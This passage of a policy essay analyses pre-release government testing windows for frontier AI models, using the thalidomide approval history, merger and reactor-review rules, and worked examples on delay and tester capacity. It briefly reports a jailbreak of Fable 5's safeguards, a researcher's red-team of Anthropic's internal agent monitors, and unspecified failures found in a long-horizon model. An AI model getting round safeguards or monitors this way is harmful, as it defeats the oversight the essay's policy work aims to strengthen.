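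Congress should also keep the fee separate from the length of the testing window. If developers negotiated both every five years, as drug companies do, they could offer more money for shorter tests. Congress could instead set the fee by a formula in law, and CAISI could set the testing period after a public consultation in which developers got no more meetings than anyone else. The law could also let CAISI keep collecting and spending the fee during a government shutdown, which the FDA can only partly do.

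## What happens when the review is unfinished at the deadline?

When a regulator misses its deadline, the default rule determines who is harmed. Letting the product go on sale before the review is finished puts the public at risk, while making it wait hurts the company and the people the product would have helped. A few rules try to penalize the regulator instead by taking away some of its money. The United States has no written default for AI models, so in practice a developer can usually release a model whether or not the testers have finished.

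### When the product goes ahead

From 1938 to 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States if the FDA did not act on its application in time. The company submitted evidence that the drug was safe, and the application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the agency intervened. The FDA could postpone that date in writing, but only to 180 days after filing. To keep the drug off the market after that, it had to offer the company a hearing and formally refuse the application before the deadline.

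FDA reviewers mostly wrote to the company that its application was incomplete and listed the faults. The company then had to resubmit it, which began a new 60 days. Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA as a medical reviewer in August 1960, recalled in an oral history for the agency that every application brought a reminder on day 59, because a forgotten one would in effect be approved. She understood that one application had been approved this way.

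Human trials still work this way. A company that wants to try a new drug on people sends the FDA its plan and its animal data, and it may start 30 days later unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". If it does, the company must wait for the FDA to lift the hold, even if the agency misses its 30-day deadline for answering the company's response. Letting a drug go ahead before the review is finished is easier to defend for a trial than for a sale, because a trial exposes far fewer people, who have agreed to take part and have doctors watching them.

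US merger law has a similar default, but the agencies can extend the wait. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the merger can close. In about 2% of deals, they send a "second request" for documents and data, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied, often many months later. To stop the merger, the agencies must still ask a court.

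Buyers sometimes restart the merger clock by withdrawing their notice and filing again, which gives the agencies another 30 days and may avoid a second request. An applicant may therefore prefer a short, certain delay to an unfinished review.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

The William S. Merrell Company wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States under the name Kevadon. Germans had been taking it as a sleeping pill since 1957. According to Warsh's *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science* (2018), Merrell already had five tons of the drug in American warehouses. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, its newest medical officer, because her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy first assignment.

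| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 September 1960 | Merrell applied |
| 10 November 1960 | Kelsey replied that the application was incomplete |
| 31 December 1960 | The *British Medical Journal* printed a letter linking the drug to painful nerve damage |
| 25 May 1961 | Kelsey wrote that Merrell apparently knew of the nerve damage and had not disclosed it openly |
| Early September 1961 | Merrell brought its investigators to a conference to argue for approval |
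| 30 November 1961 | Merrell told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing the drug |
| 8 March 1962 | Merrell withdrew its application |

The application would have taken effect on 11 November 1960. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* dates Kelsey's first letter to the day before.

Kelsey did not yet know that the drug caused birth defects. Many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies, the chemistry data had gaps, and the FDA's pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Animals could swallow large doses without harm, but they absorbed very little of the drug. Merrell sent more information, which the reviewers also found inadequate.

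Kelsey saw the British letter about a month after it appeared and asked Merrell for more proof of safety. The reviewers also reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, it might harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It declined to run another study but offered to put a warning on the label.

The company pressed Kelsey throughout and told her that it wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Warsh quotes Kelsey as recalling that company representatives telephoned as often as three times a week and also went to her superiors.

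If the FDA had let the first 60 days run out, thalidomide would have been on sale in the United States for more than a year before the news arrived from Germany. The formal postponement would also have been too short, expiring on 11 March 1961, more than eight months before the news. The agency could have refused the drug for lack of evidence, but it would have had to defend the refusal at a hearing against a company that could cite years of sales in Europe. The rule that protected Americans was therefore the one that let a reviewer restart the clock. Estimates of the number of affected babies in Europe range from 8,000 to 80,000.

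The wait did not protect everyone, because Merrell had been giving the drug to doctors for trials. The FDA had a list of 30 or 40 investigators, but more than 1,000 doctors had received thalidomide. Merrell's sales staff had told some of them that approval was close and they need not keep careful records. The FDA did not get the full list until 25 April 1962, almost five months after the German withdrawal. The agency linked ten affected births in the United States to trial supplies and at least seven to pills from abroad.

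Kelsey suspected that Merrell's file was so poor because the company thought approval would be a formality. The 60-day rule made submitting a weak file a reasonable gamble. If a company had a one-in-three chance of approval on each attempt and resubmitted immediately after every rejection, it would wait 180 days on average, probably less time than a proper trial would take. Merrell also had little reason to volunteer bad news. Its contact with the FDA had evidently seen the British letter, but did not mention it in several phone calls until Kelsey asked.

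### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten drug law had stalled in Congress before *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Both houses then passed the bill unanimously, and the Drug Amendments of 1962 became law on 10 October.

Under the law, a company could no longer sell a new drug without an approval in effect, so a drug stayed off the market if the FDA did not act. If, within its 180 days, the agency offered a hearing instead of an approval, the company had 30 days to ask for one, and the hearing had to begin within 90 days after that. The law also required companies to prove that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies.

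Congress kept a deadline but set no penalty for missing it. A company could no longer get approval just by waiting for the deadline to pass, and if the FDA was late, it faced only whatever pressure the company and its allies in Congress could apply.

The amendments also let the health secretary suspend a drug's approval at once if the secretary found an imminent hazard to public health. The secretary could not delegate this decision, and the company would get prompt notice and a chance for an expedited hearing. Before 1962, the government had to give notice and offer a hearing first. Kelsey called that process tedious, which was one reason to settle every doubt before a drug went on sale.

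### When the product waits

Most missed goal dates today are much less dramatic. The rule that stopped thalidomide also delays good drugs when reviewers are short of time. The drug company KalVista had a goal date of 17 June 2025 for a pill that treats attacks of hereditary angioedema, a rare swelling disorder. A few days earlier, the company announced that the FDA would miss the date because of a heavy workload and limited resources, and that the agency had not asked for more data. The FDA approved the pill in early July, about three weeks late. Under the 1938 rule, KalVista could have started selling it on time, and patients would have gained three weeks of treatment.

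The FDA can end a review with a refusal, which it calls a "complete response letter". The company can fix the faults listed in the letter and resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing.

Reviewers who are short of time at the goal date have poor choices. Suppose they need three more weeks to settle one question about a good drug's label. If they take the time, the company loses those weeks and the FDA records a missed goal. If they send a refusal on the goal date, the review counts as on time, but the company has to prepare an answer and may wait another two to six months for the FDA to review it. Goal dates may explain why approvals bunch just before deadlines, and they may also lead to refusals of this kind.

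It is unclear how often FDA reviewers refuse a drug to buy time, because many refusals rest on serious faults. The FDA could check by counting the refusals that were followed by approval without any new trial or factory inspection. A high count near goal dates would suggest that reviewers were using refusals this way.

The waiting rule improves the applicant's behaviour more than the reviewer's. Since a company earns nothing from a drug until the FDA approves it, it has good reason to send a full file and answer questions quickly, but also to complain to the reviewer's superiors, as Merrell did once Kelsey's letters had forced it to wait.

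Public praise can favour caution too. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August 1962, and the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits her with saving perhaps thousands of people from death or lifelong disability. Reviewers who approve a useful drug on time rarely get such praise, because nobody can identify the patients who would have suffered from a delay.

### When the regulator pays

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to enforce its deadlines for reactor reviews with fixed caps on the hourly fees it can recover, and the NRC now applies such caps to some reviews. Once the reviewers have used up the hours under the cap, the applicant stops paying for their work. This compensates the applicant a little, but the reactor still can't run until it has a licence.

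The penalty looks weak in practice. If the NRC caps a review at 10,000 hours and its staff need 13,000, it cannot bill the applicant for the extra 3,000. At the standard rate of $337 an hour, that is about $1 million, or roughly 0.1% of the $818.8 million the NRC had to collect in fiscal year 2026. Because the NRC has to recover nearly its whole budget from fees, it will probably add the missing $1 million to the annual charges that other licence holders pay on existing plants, unless Congress covers the gap.

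A stronger penalty could have worse effects. The reactor clock pauses only for a failure by the applicant, so a regulator facing a serious penalty would want to blame the applicant for every delay, and the two sides could spend weeks arguing over fault. Reviewers might also skip difficult questions. If the penalty caused the NRC to lose staff, the next review would be slower.

This kind of rule has no direct equivalent for AI testing, because neither CAISI nor AISI charges developers a fee that it could lose.

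### AI has a deadline but no rule for missing it

Executive Order 14409 gives the government no power to delay a model's release after the 30 days run out. If the testers need another week, they have to ask the developer for it. A developer that agrees gives up a week of sales, while a competitor may refuse a similar request.

Warner's bill, S.5061, does not say what happens if the NSA's testing is unfinished after 21 days. King & Spalding points out that the bill also does not provide a process for settling disagreements about the results or explain how a company would take part in a classified review.

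Under the U.S. Senate bill, a developer that broke the access rule would be fined daily until the NSA issued its guidance, so a slow test would increase the fine. If the developer kept selling and the NSA took 40 days instead of 21 to produce the guidance, the fine would grow by at least $1.9 million, while the NSA would pay no penalty for the delay.

### Two releases without a timetable

The two interventions of June 2026 show what officials and developers do when there are no rules for a late finding.

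Outside testers examined Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them found a jailbreak that worked for a wide range of dangerous requests. The government then learned of Amazon's narrower jailbreak. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

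The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when it switched off both models.

The company then had to meet an unpublished standard. White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that users could not get past the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak revealed nothing special, because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

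The partial exemption on 26 June let about 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls 18 days after its letter, but Lutnick reserved the right to reevaluate if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

On the day of that partial release, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just seen a rival refuse a request and then receive an order, so it had good reason to agree.

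OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. OpenAI had judged that the model did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. CAISI kept testing during the preview, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

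Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as the administration giving a green light. A White House official disputed that, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone made release decisions. Officially, then, the government had not held the model back, so OpenAI had no decision to appeal.

At 13 and 18 days, both delays were shorter than the 21-day window proposed in S.5061. The main problem was that nobody could have known on the first day how long they would last. Customers could not plan around a suspension with no end date, and one customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, said in its lawsuit that the harm to its developers in Canada was "existential". The interventions may still have been reasonable responses to real worries, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

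Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law. In a 4 August letter from Sen. Mark Warner's office, senators asked for much of what such a process would need, including notice to the company, a chance to present technical evidence, timelines for decisions, criteria for lifting restrictions and a route of appeal. The 1962 drug law already had versions of several of these for emergency suspensions.

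A review process also needs a way to judge how serious a late finding is. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The scale would give officials and companies a shared basis for discussion, but developers would be scoring flaws in their own products without an independent check unless the government or an outside body reviewed the scores.

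### Four defaults for one model

Suppose a developer gives testers a new model on 8 February 2027 and plans to release it to the public on 1 March. The testers lose several days to a faulty connection. By 1 March they have finished the hacking tests, but the model has given what looks like useful help with making a dangerous pathogen in 3 of 40 attempts. Specialists need until 11 March to judge whether the answers go beyond textbooks. They think there is a 20% chance the problem is serious.

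The government could let the release go ahead or hold the model until the specialists finish. It could also limit access to trusted partners, or allow the release and disclose that one part of the testing is unfinished.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the best choice depends on *H*, the harm that a dangerous model would do in ten days of public use, measured in days of the model's normal benefit. Releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.2 × *H*, and holding it loses the ten days of benefit. If the partners get 20% of the benefit and create 5% of the risk, giving the model only to them has an expected loss of eight days plus 0.01 × *H*. If releasing the model with the unfinished findings makes users and other companies careful enough to cut the harm by a quarter, the expected loss is 0.15 × *H*.

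| Default at the deadline | Expected cost if *H* = 20 days | *H* = 80 days | *H* = 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| Hold | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trusted partners only | 8.2 | 8.8 | 12 |
| Release and publish unfinished findings | 3 | 12 | 60 |

No default is best in every case. Publishing the unfinished findings is best when the danger is modest, a partners-only release when it is greater, and a hold when the possible harm is very large. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did, but a developer that publishes the weights cannot take them back, so *H* then covers more than ten days. This is a good reason to treat a release of weights more strictly.

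#### Release

This is the current default, and it rewards delay. In the example, the faulty connection helped the developer because it used up days the specialists needed to reach an answer by 1 March. Even a developer that isn't cheating has little reason to hurry its engineers. Testers can respond by telling the developer their worst suspicions early, before confirming them. That might improve safety, but it could also produce false alarms, like a reviewer's hasty refusal.

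#### Hold

A hold would give the testers the power the FDA has over drugs, so the developer would fix a broken connection within hours. But if the hold had no limit, the testers' safest choice would always be to ask for more time, because they would get the blame for a disaster and hardly any for a delay. Testers with few staff could also fall behind and keep several models off the market at once, even if none of them was dangerous.

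A hold needs both an end date and a standard for lifting it. The White House's early demand for unbreakable safeguards could have kept Fable 5 off the market indefinitely. In the example, the only standard should be whether the model's answers help with a pathogen more than existing sources do. The testers should not be able to extend the hold by starting a new line of inquiry on 10 March.

#### Trusted partners only

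GPT-5.6 went through something like this, and the executive order already allows it. The order's 30 days end when partners get the model, so testing can continue from then until the public release. The partners can use that time to fix flaws in their own systems, which is probably the main benefit if the open question is about hacking. In this example the concern is biology, so early access for banks and power companies would help much less.

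A limited release can spread, as thalidomide's did. Merrell's "investigators" were supposed to be a small, supervised group, but by the end they included more than 1,000 doctors whom the FDA could not name. OpenAI shared its list of participants with the government, and a rule should require that. The rule should also limit the number of partners and make each one keep records of use. Partners also get a head start on their competitors, so the government should publish its criteria for choosing them. Otherwise companies will spend the ten days lobbying to be included.

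#### Release with the unfinished findings published

The pregnancy warning that Merrell offered to put on thalidomide's label would have been a version of this default. The drug would have gone on sale with a statement that nobody knew whether it was safe for pregnant women. Some doctors would have heeded the warning, but others would probably have missed it, and women could have taken the drug before they knew they were pregnant. Warnings work best when the people at risk read them. A notice about pathogens doesn't help someone using an AI model for homework, and the people a pathogen might harm may never have used the model.

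The notice could also help an attacker if it included the questions that produced worrying answers. The testers could safely publish less, for example that the biology tests were unfinished and when results were due. That would still put some pressure on the developer, since a large customer might wait until 11 March to sign a contract. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so Congress would need to guarantee its right to issue such a notice.

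#### A combined rule

One rule could combine most of these options. If testers had a specific, written concern at the deadline, the developer could release the model only to trusted partners during a single extension of ten business days, and a public notice would list the unfinished tests. The developer could then release the model widely unless the government persuaded a court to extend the wait, as the merger agencies have to. The deadline would be postponed by any days the testers lost through the developer's fault. A model meant for release as downloadable weights would stay with the developer during the ten extra days.

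In the example, the specialists would have until 15 March, four days more than they need. But testers might write down a concern about every model just to get the extra ten days. Kelsey could send a letter whenever an application had gaps, which was a strength in 1960 because the files were poor. With a good file, such letters would have been an easy way to delay. Requiring a senior official to sign each extension would help, since the official would have to defend it in public. The 1962 law similarly reserved emergency suspensions for the health secretary.

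## Would a testing window slow AI development or only delay releases?

A testing window delays each model's release, but it slows development only if something also delays work on the next model. Executive Order 14409 lets the developer train its next model during the government's 30-day window, and lets its staff use the new one. Some people want the rules to delay that work too, while others fear that delaying releases alone would do too much harm.

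### Delay and rate

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days and releases it immediately. The government then asks for a 30-day testing window before each release. If the developer starts its next model on the day it hands the finished one to testers, the first release moves from day 60 to day 90 and the second from day 120 to day 150. Every release comes 30 days later, but releases are still 60 days apart, or about six a year.

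If a developer cannot start its next model until testers have cleared the last one, a 30-day testing window stretches a 60-day development cycle to 90 days. Releases fall to about four a year, and each is delayed 30 days more than the one before. The sixth model comes out 180 days late, compared with 30 days late if the developer could work on the next model during testing.

Most real cases probably fall between these two, closer to six releases a year than four. Some of the engineers who answer testers' questions and fix the problems they find would otherwise be working on the next model. If this work took up a fifth of the developer's capacity during the window, the developer would lose six days of work per model and release about 5.5 models a year.

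The delay can also be shorter than the window if outsiders test an early version while the developer is still running its own tests.

Counting releases can exaggerate how much a window slows development. A developer that has to wait 30 days after every model has a reason to make fewer, larger steps. If it makes four models in 360 days, it spends 240 days building and 120 waiting, but if it makes two, it spends 300 days building and 60 waiting. The window could therefore lead to bigger jumps between models, which are harder to test.

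### When testers run out

A testing window also requires staff, and a longer window requires more. By Little's law, the average number of reviews under way equals the number of models that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each review takes. If testers received 30 covered models a year and kept each for 30 days, they would have about 2.5 reviews under way on average. At eight testers per model, that would take 20 people. A 180-day window would mean about 15 reviews under way and 118 testers, about four times as many specialists as CAISI's regular budget could pay for.

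The table combines the two invented examples. Its last two columns assume 30 covered models a year, whatever the length of the window.

| Testing window | Releases a year if work continues | Releases a year if the next model waits | Reviews under way | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 30 days | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 45 days | 6.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 30 |
| 90 days | 6.1 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 59 |
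| 180 days | 6.1 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 118 |

These are averages, and models do not arrive evenly. If they arrived at random, testers with a 30-day window would have three or more models to test at once about 45% of the time, but 20 testers could fully staff only two. Forty testers could handle five at once, which would be enough about 96% of the time. On an average day, half the testers would be free to design new tests.

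Suppose submissions double to 60 a year and the staff stays at 20. Each year the testers can still finish only about 30 reviews, so the backlog grows by about 30 models. By the end of the first year, a newly submitted model would wait about a year before anyone looked at it.

The default rule determines what happens to those models. If a model must wait for the testers, their capacity limits the whole industry to 30 covered releases a year, however fast it builds models. If a model can go ahead at the deadline, no queue forms, and testers either skip half the models or put four people on each instead of eight. Executive Order 14409 works the second way, so a shortage of testers would weaken the tests but not slow American developers.

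### What developers do with a model before release

A clock that counts back from public release does not restrict the developer's own use of the model, which can be extensive. Anthropic has said that its staff widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development and that the model raised their productivity fourfold on average (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Its chief executive had already described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude" (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

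A fourfold gain in staff productivity does not make research four times as fast, because experiments still need computing time. But with any gain, the developer spends the testing window building its next model with a tool that nobody else has. A longer window makes this worse. With a 180-day window and a new model every 60 days, the developer's staff would be three models ahead of the public.

Models inside a company often have fewer restrictions too. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can edit experimental code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, suggested that internal systems might lack the systematic testing that released models get, but called this speculative because outsiders have little way of knowing how well developers test them.

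OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. The episode supports starting outside testing earlier, because the failures happened before any release. But it also shows that internal use can reveal problems that tests miss, so banning all internal use before testing would make such problems harder to find.

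Existing laws only partly cover internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, and to send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". Regulators also receive no underlying test data. The European Union's code of practice requires its most detailed reports only when a developer puts a model on the market.

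S.2938, the Senate bill for mandatory testing by the Energy Department, has a similar gap. Developers would have to hand over code and model weights on request, arguably even for a model that never left the company. But the bill bans deploying a noncompliant model only once the model leaves the developer's custody. The department would also have to know that an internal model existed before it could request the code and weights. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a highly capable internal system undetected for years unless an employee reported it.

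### Starting the clock earlier

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals urged Senate leaders to require more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". Their letter, published by ARI (2026), also called for mandatory independent audits. It did not propose a number of days, but the LessWrong post on internal deployment proposed a minimum wait of 10 days.

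The effect of such a wait on pace depends on how much each new model helps with research. Take the developer with a 60-day cycle again, and suppose its staff must work with the previous model until a 30-day window closes. Let *s* be how many times faster the work goes with the new model. In those 30 days the staff get through only 30/*s* days' worth of work at the new speed, so the cycle becomes

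90 − 30/s days

If the new model does not speed up the work, *s* is 1 and the cycle stays at 60 days. If it makes the work 25% faster, the cycle is 66 days, and if it doubles the speed, the cycle is 75 days. As models become better at AI research, this rule comes closer to making work on the next model wait until testing of the last one ends. A window that applies only before public release does not have this effect.

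An earlier clock would also cover more models. If developers had three internal versions for every model they released, and testers had to examine all of them, 30 models a year would become 120. With a 30-day window, about 10 reviews would be under way at once, requiring 79 testers. Charnock and colleagues suggest an approach that would take less work, in which developers report the benchmark scores of internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers would also disclose how much of their computing power goes to internal models and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

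Outsiders can examine a company's internal controls without testing every version of its models. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Work like this does not have to be tied to a release, and can continue while the developer builds its next model.

Some proposals start even earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, went further and proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were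 adequate at each new threshold of ability.

One measure of progress would be perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first draft, but without a numerical threshold nobody can work out how much the rule would slow development.

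Kwon and Casper describe two possible triggers for a rule. The first is when a model starts doing work that the company relies on, which fits the risk well but depends on the company's own reporting. The second is when a model has used a fixed amount of computing power, which is easier to check but may cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

### The case for a slower pace

On 3 September 2026 the sponsors of three state AI safety laws, among them Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked AI companies to slow down together. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The sponsors argued that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could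 act. They wanted to pace development until safety research catches up (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026).

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The signers said that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, Fortune (2026) reported.

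A testing window before release would do almost nothing for this group. In the example, the developer still builds six models a year, so safety researchers get no more time between models. They may learn more about each model, which is useful, but the state legislators asked for safety research to overtake the growth in ability. That requires a limit on training or internal use.

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security and monitoring, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. A single two-week pause is only a delay, even though it affects training. It would slow the rate of development only if it were repeated for every model, which would lengthen a 60-day cycle to 74 days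 and reduce releases to about five a year. The hold on the largest run is different because its end depends on evidence instead of a date.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after that announcement, so outsiders could not have detected the pause from its release dates. Any effect would appear in later models. The company argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, which is a good reason for a common rule. But each developer would have the same reason to break the rule if nobody could check, so the legislators were right to ask for outside verification.

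### China and the cut from 90 days to 30

President Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the executive order, with a window of up to 90 days, on 21 May 2026. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The final order allowed 30, a cut that a managing director at BGR called a minor win for the technology industry.

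In the example, the developer finishes a new model every 60 days. If it keeps working during the testing window, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 does not increase the number of releases per year, but it brings each model to customers 60 days sooner, which is worth a lot to a company that sells access. A 90-day window would keep the public one and a half models behind the developer. If the developer could not start the next model until the window closed, the same cut would raise releases from 2.4 a year to 4.1.

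Many of the industry's other complaints had little to do with the length of the window. BGR lists the government's role in setting the standard for covered models and choosing trusted partners, and a fear that a voluntary system will become mandatory. That fear has some basis. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. It also cites a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Officials would still have that power under a 14-day window.

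Senator Cruz objected to Warner's 45-day bill partly because he sees AI as a race with China. Suppose an American developer is 180 days ahead of a Chinese rival that releases at the same rate and faces no testing window. The 180-day figure is also invented. If the American developer keeps working during a 45-day window, its lead in the market shrinks to 135 days and stays there, while its lead in the laboratory does not change. If it can't start its next model until the window ends, the rival catches up at the fourth release, after 420 days.

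Every day of a testing window before public release would matter in a race with China to sell products, but the window would matter little in a race to build the strongest model, and the US government would see the model before the public did. Cruz's concern applies much more strongly to a mandatory wait before internal use or training, unless China accepted the same rule.

The arithmetic has no bearing on Cruz's other objections, including that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", as Roll Call quoted him. Slow legislating was also a problem. On the day he objected, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that his own negotiations with Klobuchar were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November election.

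### A known wait against a surprise

The five senators who wrote to the administration in August 2026 were more worried about uncertainty than delay. In their letter, released by Sen. Mark Warner's office, they argued that if access to a model can end at any time, developers may delay launches, customers may avoid building American models into critical work, and allies may look elsewhere, all of which would benefit Chinese models.

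If only the number of days matters, a fixed testing window seems worse than occasional suspensions. Suppose one release in ten leads to an 18-day suspension like Anthropic's in June. That hypothetical rate averages 1.8 days per release, against 30 days for a window that applies to every release. Even if the window prevented every suspension, it would reduce the total harm from delays only if a day of unexpected suspension did more than about 17 times as much harm as a day of planned delay. This is plausible for a company that has built its product on the model and loses access overnight, but much less so for a customer who can switch to another model in an afternoon.

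A testing window would not prevent every suspension, since Fable 5 was suspended even though the government had tested it before release. If a window halved the number of suspensions, a day of unplanned suspension would have to cost about 33 times as much as a day of planned delay for the window to break even.

The senators' evidence for a shift to Chinese models is weak. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, but that reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched. They also noted that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused to help. Those refusals came from the American models' safeguards, which a testing window would not loosen and might tighten.

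Their best point is about rules, which the government could publish in advance without delaying any release. The United States instead has a window with a known maximum length and an unknown standard. In October, Democrats were still pressing the White House to release the order's framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

A predictable testing window can also be less effective at slowing development. Because a fixed wait is easy to plan around, a developer can keep building through it. A hold that lasts until the evidence is good enough can slow development, but customers and investors cannot know when it will end. OpenAI chose this kind of limit for itself when it put its largest training run on hold in August.
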